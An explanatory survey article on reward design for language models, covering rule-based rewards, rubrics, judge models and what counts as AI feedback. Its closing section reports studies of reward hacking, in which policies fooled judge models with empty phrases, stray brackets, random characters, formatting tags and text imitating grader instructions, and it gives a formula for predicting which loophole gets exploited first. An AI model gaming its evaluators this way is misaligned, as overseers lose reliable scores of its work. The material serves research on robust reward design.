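| Disallowed | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Rule-based reward | | 0.93 | −0.14 | −1.00 |
| Helpfulness reward | | 1.20 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Total | | 2.13 | 1.36 | 2.50 |

The rules rank the three replies correctly, but the instructions still get the highest total because the helpfulness model scores them so highly. Multiplying the weights by ten changes the totals to 10.5, 0.1 and −6.5, and the short refusal comes out well ahead.

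When Mu and colleagues used the small weights, only 2.9 per cent of the policy's responses to such requests were ideal refusals. The figure rose to 67.5 per cent with weights ten times as large, and to 76.7 per cent with fitted weights. The written rules were the same each time, so much of their effect depended on weights that the rules do not specify.

### How well the rules worked

The method depends heavily on the grader. Mu and colleagues tried four sizes of model, and average accuracy on the propositions rose with size, from 43.78 per cent to 68.05, 74.84 and 93.63 per cent. The smallest model did worse than random guessing. It was right about insulting language only 2 per cent of the time, as one would expect from a model that answers "yes" to almost everything. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had refined the questions on the same labelled responses.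 Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests.

For the main human evaluation, researchers from the team judged responses without knowing which policy had produced them:

| Policy | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

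F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a policy must do well on both to score highly. The policy trained on human safety labels loses only because it refuses too much, which Mu and colleagues traced to their data. Their first policy trained on human labels had refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had ranked a refusal below a helpful answer for too few of the safe prompts, so the reward model scored the two almost equally. The researchers added refusals to the data by hand and trained again, which produced the 91.7. That score reflects the balance of examples in one small dataset at least as much as the quality of human judgement.

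The rules' lead over helpfulness training alone is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so these prompts barely distinguish the two. A harder test used unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the reward, rated 86 per cent of responses as safe after helpfulness training alone, 95 per cent with rules and 99 per cent with human safety labels. Together, the tests suggest that the rules made the policy much safer with few extra needless refusals, while the human labels made it safer still but added more needless refusals.

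Mu and colleagues say the method suits behaviour that people can describe in clear rules, and that a high-quality essay would be harder to specify. For tasks like essay writing, they suggest using rules for simple requirements, like avoiding slang, and a reward model trained on human preferences for the rest.

### Rubrics since 2025

Developers have since extended the approach to essays, medical answers and research reports by writing separate rules for each prompt. The usual name for such a list is a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula:

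r(x,y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ,x,y)

Each cₖ is a criterion, s is the score for that criterion alone, and wₖ is its weight. This is the rule-based part of Mu and colleagues' formula, with criteria in place of features.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs rubric writers to list 7 to 20 items per question. Essential items get a weight of 5, less important ones get 1 to 4, and common mistakes get −1 or −2. For a question about kidney stones, one essential item is that the answer names a particular type of CT scan as the most sensitive test. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which applies rubrics to a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations, a judge model scores each item as 0, 0.5 or 1. If the two schemes were combined, an answer that fully meets an item of weight 5, half meets one of weight 4 and makes a mistake of weight −2 would get 5 + 2 − 2 = 5 points out of a possible 9.

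Scoring this way can be cheap. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge model cost about $12 for 50 steps of training a small policy on about 320 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The average rubric score on those prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

The judge can also supply some of the criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced a judge model called DeepSeek-GRM, whose prompt contains general criteria and an instruction to add others that fit the question. The judge weights the criteria, analyses the responses step by step, and scores each response from 1 to 10. A developer who uses this prompt has written only part of the standard that the policy trains on.

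### Generative reward models in current systems

DeepSeek-GRM is a generative reward model, a judge model that produces its score by generating text. Developers now use such models to train major systems, often with the same model as both judge and policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early case. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek used the model's own judgements as feedback, with a vote over repeated judgements to make them more reliable. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy from 87.0 to 89.6 per cent.

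Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes a model that similarly acts as "its own critic", giving rubric-based feedback on tasks without a checkable answer. According to an outside account, *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first trained the model's judgement on existing preference datasets, then had a second copy of the model compare pairs of responses against three rubrics.

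DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) by dropping conventional reward models, which need large sets of human comparisons, for tasks that a program can't check. It still uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer. For the other tasks, the policy itself scores responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. But because the same model writes and scores the answers, any gap in its knowledge is likely to affect both the answer and its score.

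These rewards train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. DeepSeek then distills more than ten specialists into the released model, training it to match their token probabilities on text that it generates itself. This last stage uses no rubric scores, so the rewards influence the released model through the specialists. Constitutional AI similarly uses a trained model as an intermediate step between the written principles and the final policy.

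Developers also train judges before using them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score sample responses against a rubric, and their median score on each criterion becomes the target. A smaller judge then learns to reproduce those targets through its own reinforcement learning. This is distillation too, but the smaller judge still receives the rubric as input, so a developer can change the criteria without retraining it.

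Such training of the judge usually helps the policy, though the benefit may not last through a long run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies on scores from small judges and rated the policies on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy peaked at 961 with a specially trained judge and at 476 with an untrained one. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy reached 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy was at 542.

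The most accurate judge on a fixed test did not necessarily produce the best policy. Lee and colleagues had seen the same thing on a small scale, when the less accurate of two summary reward models (74.2 against 77.9 per cent) led to the better policy. They concluded that the way to assess a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people evaluate the result.

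## Does a fixed classifier count as AI feedback?

AWS presents its hate-speech classifier and Claude as two sources of AI feedback. Researchers usually define RLAIF as reinforcement learning in which a language model replaces the people who judge responses. By that definition, Claude counts but the classifier doesn't, because it learned from people's judgements. But the published definitions differ on some points, and many existing scorers fall between AWS's two examples.

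### Two meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed" can mean that a scorer's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while the policy trains. R4 Target, the hate-speech classifier, is fixed in this sense, but so are most judge models. In direct RLAIF, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the judge scores responses throughout the run "without undergoing training". DeepSeek-V4 is an exception because its policy learns to judge and to answer in the same process.

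"Fixed" can also mean that nobody can change the criterion by instruction. Suppose a developer puts the sentence "Rate how polite this reply is" in front of a response and sends both to R4 Target. The classifier checks the added sentence for hate along with the response, and still outputs one logit for "hate" and one for "not hate". Given the same text, Claude would rate the reply's politeness. The classifier computes r(y), a reward model computes r(x,y), and a judge model computes s(c,x,y), where c is a criterion written in words.

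A scorer can be fixed in one sense but not the other. If a developer retrains a reward model on new comparisons halfway through a run, its weights change, but it still can't take the criterion c as input. A typical judge model has frozen weights, but its criterion can be edited.

The relevant sense of "fixed" here is a fixed criterion, because only the criterion separates R4 Target from Claude. The difference appears mostly between runs, since developers tend not to change the written criterion once a run has started. Even with Claude, developers have limited control. AWS's instruction asks Claude to rate toxicity, but what Claude treats as toxic depends on weights that AWS's customers can't edit.

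### Three tests

People who call a reward "AI feedback" seem to rely on one of three tests:

- **Emission:** a machine produces the score.
- **Provenance:** an AI made the judgements that the scorer learned from.
- **Application:** the scorer applies criteria stated in its input.

R4 Target passes the emission test and fails the other two.

### Emission: a machine produces the score

On this view, feedback is the signal that measures how well the policy did. In the AWS example, a neural network computes that signal as a number, with no person involved in the run. A neural network is a form of AI, so the policy learns from AI feedback. Anyone can apply this test by looking at the training code, without finding out who labelled which dataset. The test also captures a real difference from training in which people rate every response by hand.

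The main weakness of counting any signal produced by a model as AI feedback is that ordinary RLHF would qualify too, since a reward model scores every response. Bai and colleagues note that the reward in RLHF "actually comes from an AI preference model". They describe this as an early step towards using AI for supervision, but they don't call it RLAIF. Under this criterion, the policy Ziegler and colleagues trained on human choices in 2019 would count as RLAIF, three years before the term existed, and Lee and colleagues' comparison of RLAIF with RLHF would be a comparison of two kinds of RLAIF.

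Someone who favours the emission test could accept this and let the names overlap, with "human feedback" describing the labels and "AI feedback" describing the scorer. Most runs would then be both. This is consistent, but it makes "RLAIF" nearly useless for telling one method from another. Researchers would also need a new term for replacing human labellers with a language model, the practice Bai and colleagues coined "RLAIF" to describe.

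Another option is to exclude any scorer that learned from human judgements. This restores the contrast with RLHF but also excludes R4 Target. Keeping R4 Target would mean excluding only scorers that learned from human comparisons. That narrower rule seems hard to justify, because it counts a person's judgement that "A is better than B" as human feedback but not the same person's judgement that "this is hateful".

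### Lambert's case for a broader category

In the 2023 Interconnects newsletter post *Beyond human data*, three years before his textbook, Lambert argued that developers were neglecting RLAIF, partly because Anthropic had introduced it in the same paper as Constitutional AI and readers had taken the two terms as synonyms. He wrote that AI feedback could loosely be seen as "just another learned function", and that developers could use any other function in its place. He proposed calling training on any computed measure of success "reinforcement learning from computational feedback", or RLCF.

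Lambert counts Hugging Face's detoxification example as RLCF, along with training a coding model to pass unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output. Another of his examples is a project that rewarded a model for not disclosing sensitive information, with the reward supplied by a system that detects names and similar details. He also suggested rewarding text for its length or images for their average colour, though he didn't know whether either would be useful.

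The practical argument is strong. A computed reward needs no new human labels, so small teams can try ideas quickly. It also works outside language. These advantages apply to both R4 Target and Claude, and the training algorithm uses their rewards in the same way.

But this argument supports a wider category, and R4 Target can belong to that category without being AI feedback. The post does not consistently separate the two. It classes the detoxification example as RLCF, yet near the end it uses "RLAIF/RLCF" as if the names were interchangeable. It also describes the "core part" of Anthropic's paper as using a model rather than people for preference data, which applies the provenance test. Interconnects lists the absence of human intervention among RLAIF's advantages, but this holds for a run with R4 Target only if one ignores the people who labelled the classifier's training data.

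Later authors classify rewards differently. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, puts unit tests and checks against a known answer under "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Liu and colleagues do the same, citing a 2025 paper led by Lambert for the name. R4 Target doesn't fit there either, since nothing verifies whether its scores are correct. Rewards like the one in the detoxification example therefore have no standard name of their own, which may be one reason people stretch "AI feedback" to cover them.

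### Provenance: an AI made the judgements

In "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), "human" refers to the people whose choices trained the reward model. By analogy, "AI" in RLAIF should refer to whatever replaced those people. This closely matches Constitutional AI, where Bai and colleagues describe everything after the labelling as "exactly the same as RLHF". Both pipelines train the same kind of reward model, so the new name can only refer to the new labeller.

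One could object that there may be no AI feedback at all, because every label traces back to people. Judge models learn from text that people wrote, and many also learn from human ratings. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason before answering, they used an assistant that they had already trained with RLHF, so its labels could be considered indirect human feedback.

The usual solution is to look only at the most recent judgement and ask who compared these particular responses by this particular criterion. Similarly, we say that a teacher marked an exam even though other people taught the teacher. The people who trained that assistant had chosen the more helpful of two responses, but none of them compared the new responses for harm. In the main experiments, the judge had no training on human preferences. The PaLM 2 models that Lee and colleagues used as judges had been trained to follow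 instructions, but not with reinforcement learning.

Stopping at the most recent judgement, however, can oddly give a network and its copy different results. Suppose a developer has R4 Target compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trains a second network on the results. The second network passes the provenance test because it learned from an AI's judgements, while R4 Target fails. Yet the second network is an imperfect copy of R4 Target, and its criterion comes from the same annotators. Ziegler and colleagues did nearly this with their product-review classifier, which they treated as a stand-in for human labellers.

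Lee and colleagues' definition avoids this problem. They require the labeller to be an "off-the-shelf" language model, meaning one trained for general use and not fine-tuned for a specific task. R4 Target was built for one task, so neither it nor its copy would qualify. Taken literally, though, the condition is too strict for current practice. Developers now train models specifically as judges, such as the small judge trained to reproduce frontier models' rubric scores, and few people would deny that these models give AI feedback. Unlike R4 Target, these judges still take written criteria as input.

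### Application: the scorer uses criteria stated in its input

Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harm with written principles. Arguably, AI feedback essentially means that a system evaluates a response against a stated standard. A classifier that doesn't take a standard as input can only estimate how its annotators would have labelled the text.

A simple check is to change the criterion while keeping the response the same, and see whether the score changes to match. If AWS rewrote its instruction so that +5 meant high toxicity, Claude's rating of "I like you." should move from +5 to about −5. R4 Target has no input for the new instruction.

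This test is the most useful one for a developer who expects to revise the goal of training, but it doesn't work as a definition of RLAIF. Constitutional AI's own preference model fails it because the model never receives the principles as input. Lee and colleagues' standard pipeline fails for the same reason, so only direct RLAIF passes.

One could fix the definition by applying the test to the judge that made the labels instead of to the finished scorer. Constitutional AI then meets it, because its judge received a principle with every pair. But this version depends on where the labels came from, so it is the provenance test with a condition on the labeller. It has much the same effect as Lee and colleagues' "off-the-shelf" requirement, with the advantage of including specially trained judges that can still accept a rubric.

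### How researchers define RLAIF

Published definitions of AI feedback mostly depend on where the feedback comes from, but they differ on whether a language model's score can serve directly as the reward. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes RLAIF as using an AI model instead of a person to generate preference data. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, reserving "RLAIF" for pairwise preferences and listing direct evaluation by a language model as a separate technique.

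| Source | What the AI supplies | Which kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Comparisons | A language model given a principle |
| Lee and colleagues | Comparisons or scores | An "off-the-shelf" language model |
| Murphy | Comparisons or scores | A language model with a prompt |
| Patel | Mainly comparisons | A "powerful AI model" |
| Liu and colleagues | Comparisons or scores | "Capable language models" |
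| *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* | Comparisons | General models such as GPT and Llama |
| Lambert's textbook | Mainly comparisons | Mostly language models |

Murphy comes closest to including application, since he notes that the language model needs a prompt specifying how to judge. Patel similarly describes RLAIF as "principled AI feedback" in a summary of the field and lists direct RLAIF among the methods.

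Liu and colleagues give the clearest formal description of RLAIF. It replaces P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x, with P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a language model does. The statistical questions are how closely the two agree and how any bias affects later training. R4 Target doesn't fit this description well. Its "not hate" probability estimates what human annotators would say, so it plays the same role as the reward model in RLHF, which estimates P_human from a sample of choices.

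The form of the score does not matter under this definition. In one project that Liu and colleagues count as RLAIF, GPT-4o marks medical answers as right or wrong. The reward is binary, like the result of a unit test, but a language model decides it.

By 2026, Lambert was using "RLAIF" more narrowly than in his newsletter. His textbook describes it as an approach in which AIs "approximate the human data piece of the pipeline". His broader term, "AI feedback", covers the use of AI to produce data about the quality of an input, for training or evaluation. On a generous reading, that could include a classifier's score, so AWS's usage is unusual but not baseless.

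### Sparrow: written rules and human labels

Sparrow is a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions, searching the web when needed. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained it to follow 23 written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They showed each participant one rule and asked them to try to get the model to break it in conversation. The participant then recorded whether the model had broken the rule.

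A rule model was trained on these records to take a rule and a conversation and predict whether a person would say the chatbot broke that rule. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned from these predictions and from the scores of preference models trained on people's choices between responses. When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, it did so in 8 per cent of conversations.

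The rule model passes the application test, at least for its own 23 rules. It might also work with a new rule, depending on how well it generalises from so few examples. A developer therefore couldn't edit its rules as freely as the instructions to a general judge. The model fails the provenance test because people made every judgement it learned from. Glaese and colleagues call their method RLHF. Their paper came out three months before Constitutional AI, so rewards based on written rules are older than the term RLAIF.

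### Small preference models with machine labels

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, including toxicity, factuality and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each model learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons of pairs of responses. The toxicity model resembles R4 Target in structure, since it scores only one thing and no instruction can change what it scores. It differs mainly in that a language model made its training judgements.

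During training, a formula combines the separate scores, for instance as a weighted sum:

f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the score for the i-th principle and wᵢ is its weight. Williams also tried other formulas, such as taking the lowest score or the median, and found no clear difference between them. In a test with human raters, a version of Llama 2 trained this way beat one trained on a single preference model by a large margin. When much smaller GPT-2 networks served as the preference models, the two approaches did equally well.

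A developer can adjust this reward without retraining the preference models, but only by changing their weights. Williams fitted the weights to a dataset of human preferences and found that the weight for sycophancy was negative, which indicates that the people in the dataset had preferred more sycophantic responses. A developer who disagrees can set that weight to zero. Adding a new principle, such as avoiding slang, requires new comparisons and another preference model.

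The fitted weights also make the source of the feedback less clear. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each quality separately, but human choices determined how much each quality counted. Williams calls the method a form of RLAIF, and Patel classifies it the same way, presumably because of the labels.

### Classifiers trained from a constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on text generated from a constitution of written principles. The finished classifiers don't receive those principles as input. To produce the training text, Anthropic gave a language model the constitution and had it write requests covering the constitution's categories. The model then wrote both harmful and harmless outputs for those requests, and another prompted model filtered out accidental refusals. Anthropic built the classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, but a developer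 could use their output as a reward, as Hugging Face did with R4 Target's.

In Constitutional AI, the language model chooses a label for an existing text. For Anthropic's classifier data, the model is given a label and writes a text to match. Nobody has to judge the text afterwards, so the label is wrong whenever the model fails to write what the developers asked for, which is why the refusals had to be removed. It seems fair to say that an AI made the judgements, because the texts it writes as examples of harmful output determine what the classifier learns to detect.

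*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes a similar approach to a multilingual filter for user inputs. Its constitution lists the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism or support for victims. The developers settle this text before generating any training data, so later edits would not affect the classifier until they generated new data and retrained it. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, most other safety filters learn from a fixed set of broad categories, as R4 Target did.

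A prompted classifier, by contrast, is a general language model that receives the safety policy each time it checks a text, so a developer can change the criterion by editing the policy. It is effectively a judge model, and it passes the application test. Anthropic evaluated prompted classifiers first but preferred fine-tuned ones, because training let it fix weaknesses systematically and a specialised model needs less computing power. A developer choosing a reward faces a similar trade-off between saving computing power and keeping the criterion easy to change.

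### Probes and unit tests

Some recent rewards are based on a model's internal activity instead of its text. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a probe estimates the model's confidence in its own statements, and training rewards the policy for statements with high estimated confidence. This reduced hallucinations, or made-up facts, by 58 per cent. Running the probe cost about a hundredth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

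*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) describes a reward model with about 46 million parameters that scores reasoning from patterns of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. The score adjusts a reward for completing the task, so the policy learns from both.

Both scorers have a fixed criterion and fail the application test. Their provenance is harder to settle. If people marked which statements were true in a probe's training data, the probe learned from human judgements. But those labels only taught it which activations go with true statements. When it scores a new statement, the information about whether that statement is true comes from the language model's own activations. In one sense, its score is more thoroughly AI feedback than the score of a preference model trained on AI labels. Some researchers avoid the question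 by using another name. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions "reinforcement learning from internal feedback", in which a model learns from its own internal signals without external reward.

Unit tests are a simpler case because a program runs the code and checks whether the output is correct. They fail the provenance test because they have no training labels, and the application test because they have no written criterion for a model to interpret. They pass the emission test only if every program counts as AI. Lambert's term "computational feedback" does cover them, which is a reason to use the word "computational".

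| Scorer | Emission | Provenance | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier (R4 Target) | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model in RLHF | Yes | No | No |
| Constitutional AI's preference model | Yes | Yes for harm, no for helpfulness | No |
| Judge model in direct RLAIF | Yes | No separate labels | Yes |
| Sparrow's rule model | Yes | No | Yes, for its 23 rules |
| Williams's preference models | Yes | Yes, but human choices set the weights | No |
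| Classifier trained on text written from a constitution | Yes | Yes, through the texts | No |
| Classifier prompted with a safety policy | Yes | No separate labels | Yes |
| Probe of internal activity | Yes | Depends on the probe's labels | No |
| Unit tests | Only if any program counts as AI | No | No |

### Which test fits the original usage

Provenance fits best. The strongest evidence is that Bai and colleagues use the word "hybrid" for their preference model, which mixes human and machine labels. This description makes sense only if the source of the labels is what matters. By the emission test, the model would be wholly AI, and by the application test, it wouldn't be AI feedback at all. Bai and colleagues also list Sparrow among systems trained with RLHF, despite its written rules.

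Direct RLAIF doesn't fit this original usage exactly, because it has no separate set of labels and the judge learned mostly from general text. Lee and colleagues reasonably extended the term to cover it, because the same kind of model makes the same kind of judgement. The term therefore now covers two routes, in which a language model evaluates responses by some criterion and its evaluations become either the training labels or the reward itself.

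Someone could still reply that R4 Target also evaluates responses and that its evaluations become the reward. That depends on what counts as a judgement. R4 Target estimates how its annotators would have labelled a text. If that is a judgement of its own, then so is a reward model's estimate of which response people would have preferred, and RLHF becomes RLAIF again. R4 Target and the RLHF reward model get the same result on all three tests, so the tests can't count only one of them as AI feedback.

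## Which kind of reward is easier to exploit?

A fixed classifier seems easier to exploit than a judge model, but experiments only partly support this. R4 Target scores only hate, so a policy trained on its output can produce repetitive, false or irrelevant text without losing reward. A judge model can take these faults into account if its instructions mention them. In mathematics, however, one classifier has been harder to exploit than most judge models.

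Small weaknesses in a scorer matter because training tends to find them. Liu, Shi and Sun treat a score as the response's real value plus an error:

r̂(x,y) = u(x,y) + ε(x,y)

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and the scorer rates 999 of them correctly but rates the last one five points too high. The average error is only 0.005 points, so the scorer would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. But if those five points give the last response the highest score, a policy trained on these scores for long enough will produce it almost every time.

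Some errors arise because the scorer doesn't measure a quality, so that quality can decline without lowering the score. Others are false positives, high scores for responses that fail on what the scorer is supposed to measure. A judge model with broad instructions should miss fewer qualities than a classifier does. Most of the experiments address a separate question, whether it also gives fewer false positives.

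The direct tests of toxicity classifiers are old, and their results conflict. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) used a classifier from *Learning from the Worst*, the project behind R4 Target, as its reward. The model being trained was supposed to find prompts that draw toxic replies, but it earned high scores for prompts that drew none. Replacing the classifier with Llama Guard reduced the problem. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found no such overfitting to a toxicity classifier of the same architecture, since other classifiers and GPT-4 largely agreed with that classifier's scores.

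### Verifiers in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of classifiers. It studies verifiers, which are scorers that check whether a policy's final answer matches a known correct one. When a verifier with hand-written rules accepts an answer, it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But it also rejects about 14 per cent of correct answers, for example because the policy wrote 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model check the answers the rules rejected.

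Most of the models tested are generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. One family, xVerify, is discriminative and outputs only the verdict, much like a fixed classifier with the categories "correct" and "incorrect".

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a generative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 examples. On answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct ones it identified rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and it produced fewer false positives. They then used the verifier to train a policy and compared its rewards with those of GPT-4o, whose verdicts had agreed almost perfectly with people's. The two stayed close for about 450 steps. After that, the verifier's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply.

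The policy had begun to submit single symbols or long strings of random characters instead of answers. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only an opening bracket. The verifier treated the bracket as a set containing 0.3 and judged it equivalent to the correct answer. On a group of maths tests, the best version of this policy averaged 55.6 per cent, barely above the 55.0 per cent of a policy trained with rules alone. A policy trained with the same verifier before it was fine-tuned, when it was less accurate, reached 57.3 per cent.

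To find out how common the weakness was, Huang and colleagues took 471 maths problems and wrote 13 types of bad answer, including meaningless symbols, bare claims to be correct, and text that imitated instructions to the grader. For each problem, they gave every verifier one example of each type and counted how often it accepted the answer as correct.

| Verifier | Parameters | Accepted on average | Accepted for the most successful type |
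|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify (discriminative) | 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify (discriminative) | 3 billion | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' verifier | 1.5 billion | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 1.5 billion | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| General-Verifier | 1.5 billion | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5, general model | 7 billion | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5, general model | 72 billion | 1.2% | 10.0% |
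| Qwen2.5-Math, specialised for maths | 72 billion | 12.0% | 37.8% |

They then trained a policy with the larger xVerify model as the second check after the rules. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every checkpoint they list, up to step 550. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose to 21.7 per cent by the end, at least as high as with any other verifier they had tried on the same training data.

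### Why xVerify was harder to fool

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a generative verifier has to write text before it reaches a verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text, as the bracket did. A discriminative verifier has no such step. Second, the training objective may matter. Training a model only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones encourages it to disregard everything else, whereas training it to write whole explanations may teach it habits of style that happen to accompany correct answers.

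The experiments can't separate these explanations, because xVerify and the generative verifiers also differ in their training data. Huang and colleagues trained their verifier on other models' ordinary attempts at problems, which would rarely include an empty answer. It may have become easier to fool simply because its training data contained so few nonsense answers.

The training run with xVerify is also weaker evidence than the table. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wasn't exploited in its own training run, even though it accepted 12.3 per cent of the bad answers in the test. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness, so a run without exploitation doesn't prove that a verifier is robust.

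The result also doesn't transfer directly to R4 Target. xVerify is a language model fine-tuned for verification, and its input includes the question and the correct answer. Its verdict is binary, so once the policy answers correctly, it can't increase its reward further. R4 Target receives no reference text, and its "not hate" logit has no upper limit. In the same comparison, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted only 1.2 per cent of the bad answers, despite having no special verifier training. The table therefore shows that small generative verifiers are fragile, but not that all judge models are.

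### Answers with nothing in them

That 1.2 per cent does not seem to hold elsewhere. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that collapsed while the same Qwen2.5 model was the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Many were phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

Zhao and colleagues collected ten such responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, and tested them on a range of judges. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and the empty response, and had to say whether the response was correct. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, the average false positive rates were:

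| Judge | Empty responses marked correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger judges are often more vulnerable, but Huang and colleagues found that larger general models usually accept fewer bad answers. Differences in the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues tested 13 types of bad answer, but none were phrases that merely introduce a solution. Their prompt for general models also left out the question and told the model to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question made their judges much harder to fool, possibly because a judge that sees the question starts to solve it and then grades its own solution. A larger model would be more likely to get that solution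 right.

*RLSR* (2025) agrees with Huang on size. In its experiments on formal reasoning tasks, policies quickly learned to manipulate small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o was resistant. The three studies suggest that a judge's size is a poor guide to how easily it can be exploited unless the developer also tests the exact prompt and the kinds of bad answer a policy might produce.

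Zhao and colleagues also found a simple remedy. To the 160,000 graded responses used to train an existing verifier, they added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as incorrect, and fine-tuned the same starting model on the enlarged set. On one set of harder questions, the older verifier accepted a typical empty phrase 10.9 per cent of the time, and the new one 2.0 per cent. The new verifier's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers remained very high. Both verifiers have the same size and the same yes-or-no output, so the improvement must come from the added examples. Much of xVerify's robustness could likewise come from its training data.

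### The same training with rules and with a judge

These tests show how often a judge accepts bad answers, but not how much damage this does in training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems and changing only the reward. In some runs, a rule-based program checked the format and the final answer. In others, a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the problem, the correct answer and the response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5.

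They also compared training with no restraint, with the usual drift penalty, and with gradient regularization, which penalises the size of the gradient. Gradient regularization steers the policy towards regions where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the reward. The idea is that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks in the reward, where a wrong answer with some odd formatting scores far higher than a nearly identical answer without it.

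| Accuracy on new problems | 0.5B policy, rules | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rules | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When the smaller policy was trained without restraint, the judge's ratings of it kept climbing after its real accuracy had begun to fall. Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy fill its responses with brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger policy's accuracy ended at 1.9 per cent, far lower than before training, although this figure comes from a single run. Both restraints helped, and gradient regularization helped more, but every judge-trained policy still did worse than its rule-trained counterpart.

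The judge was as small as those Huang and colleagues found easy to fool, so a stronger judge should do less damage. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularization could fail, or even encourage hacking, if a judge is wrong across a broad, flat region instead of at a sharp peak.

### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses that training never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that a developer can often predict which one a policy will exploit first. Reinforcement learning can only reward a bad answer that the policy actually produces. They therefore multiply the number of responses per training step (N), the share of them that contain a given type of bad answer (p), and the rate at which the judge accepts that type (FPR, for false positive rate):

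exposure = N · p · FPR

Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per step. If 4 per cent contain one type of bad answer and the judge accepts it 61 per cent of the time, the exposure is about 6.2 rewarded responses per step. If another type appears in only 1 per cent of responses but the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, the exposure is about 2.3. Training is predicted to exploit the more common type, even though the judge accepts the rarer one at a higher rate.

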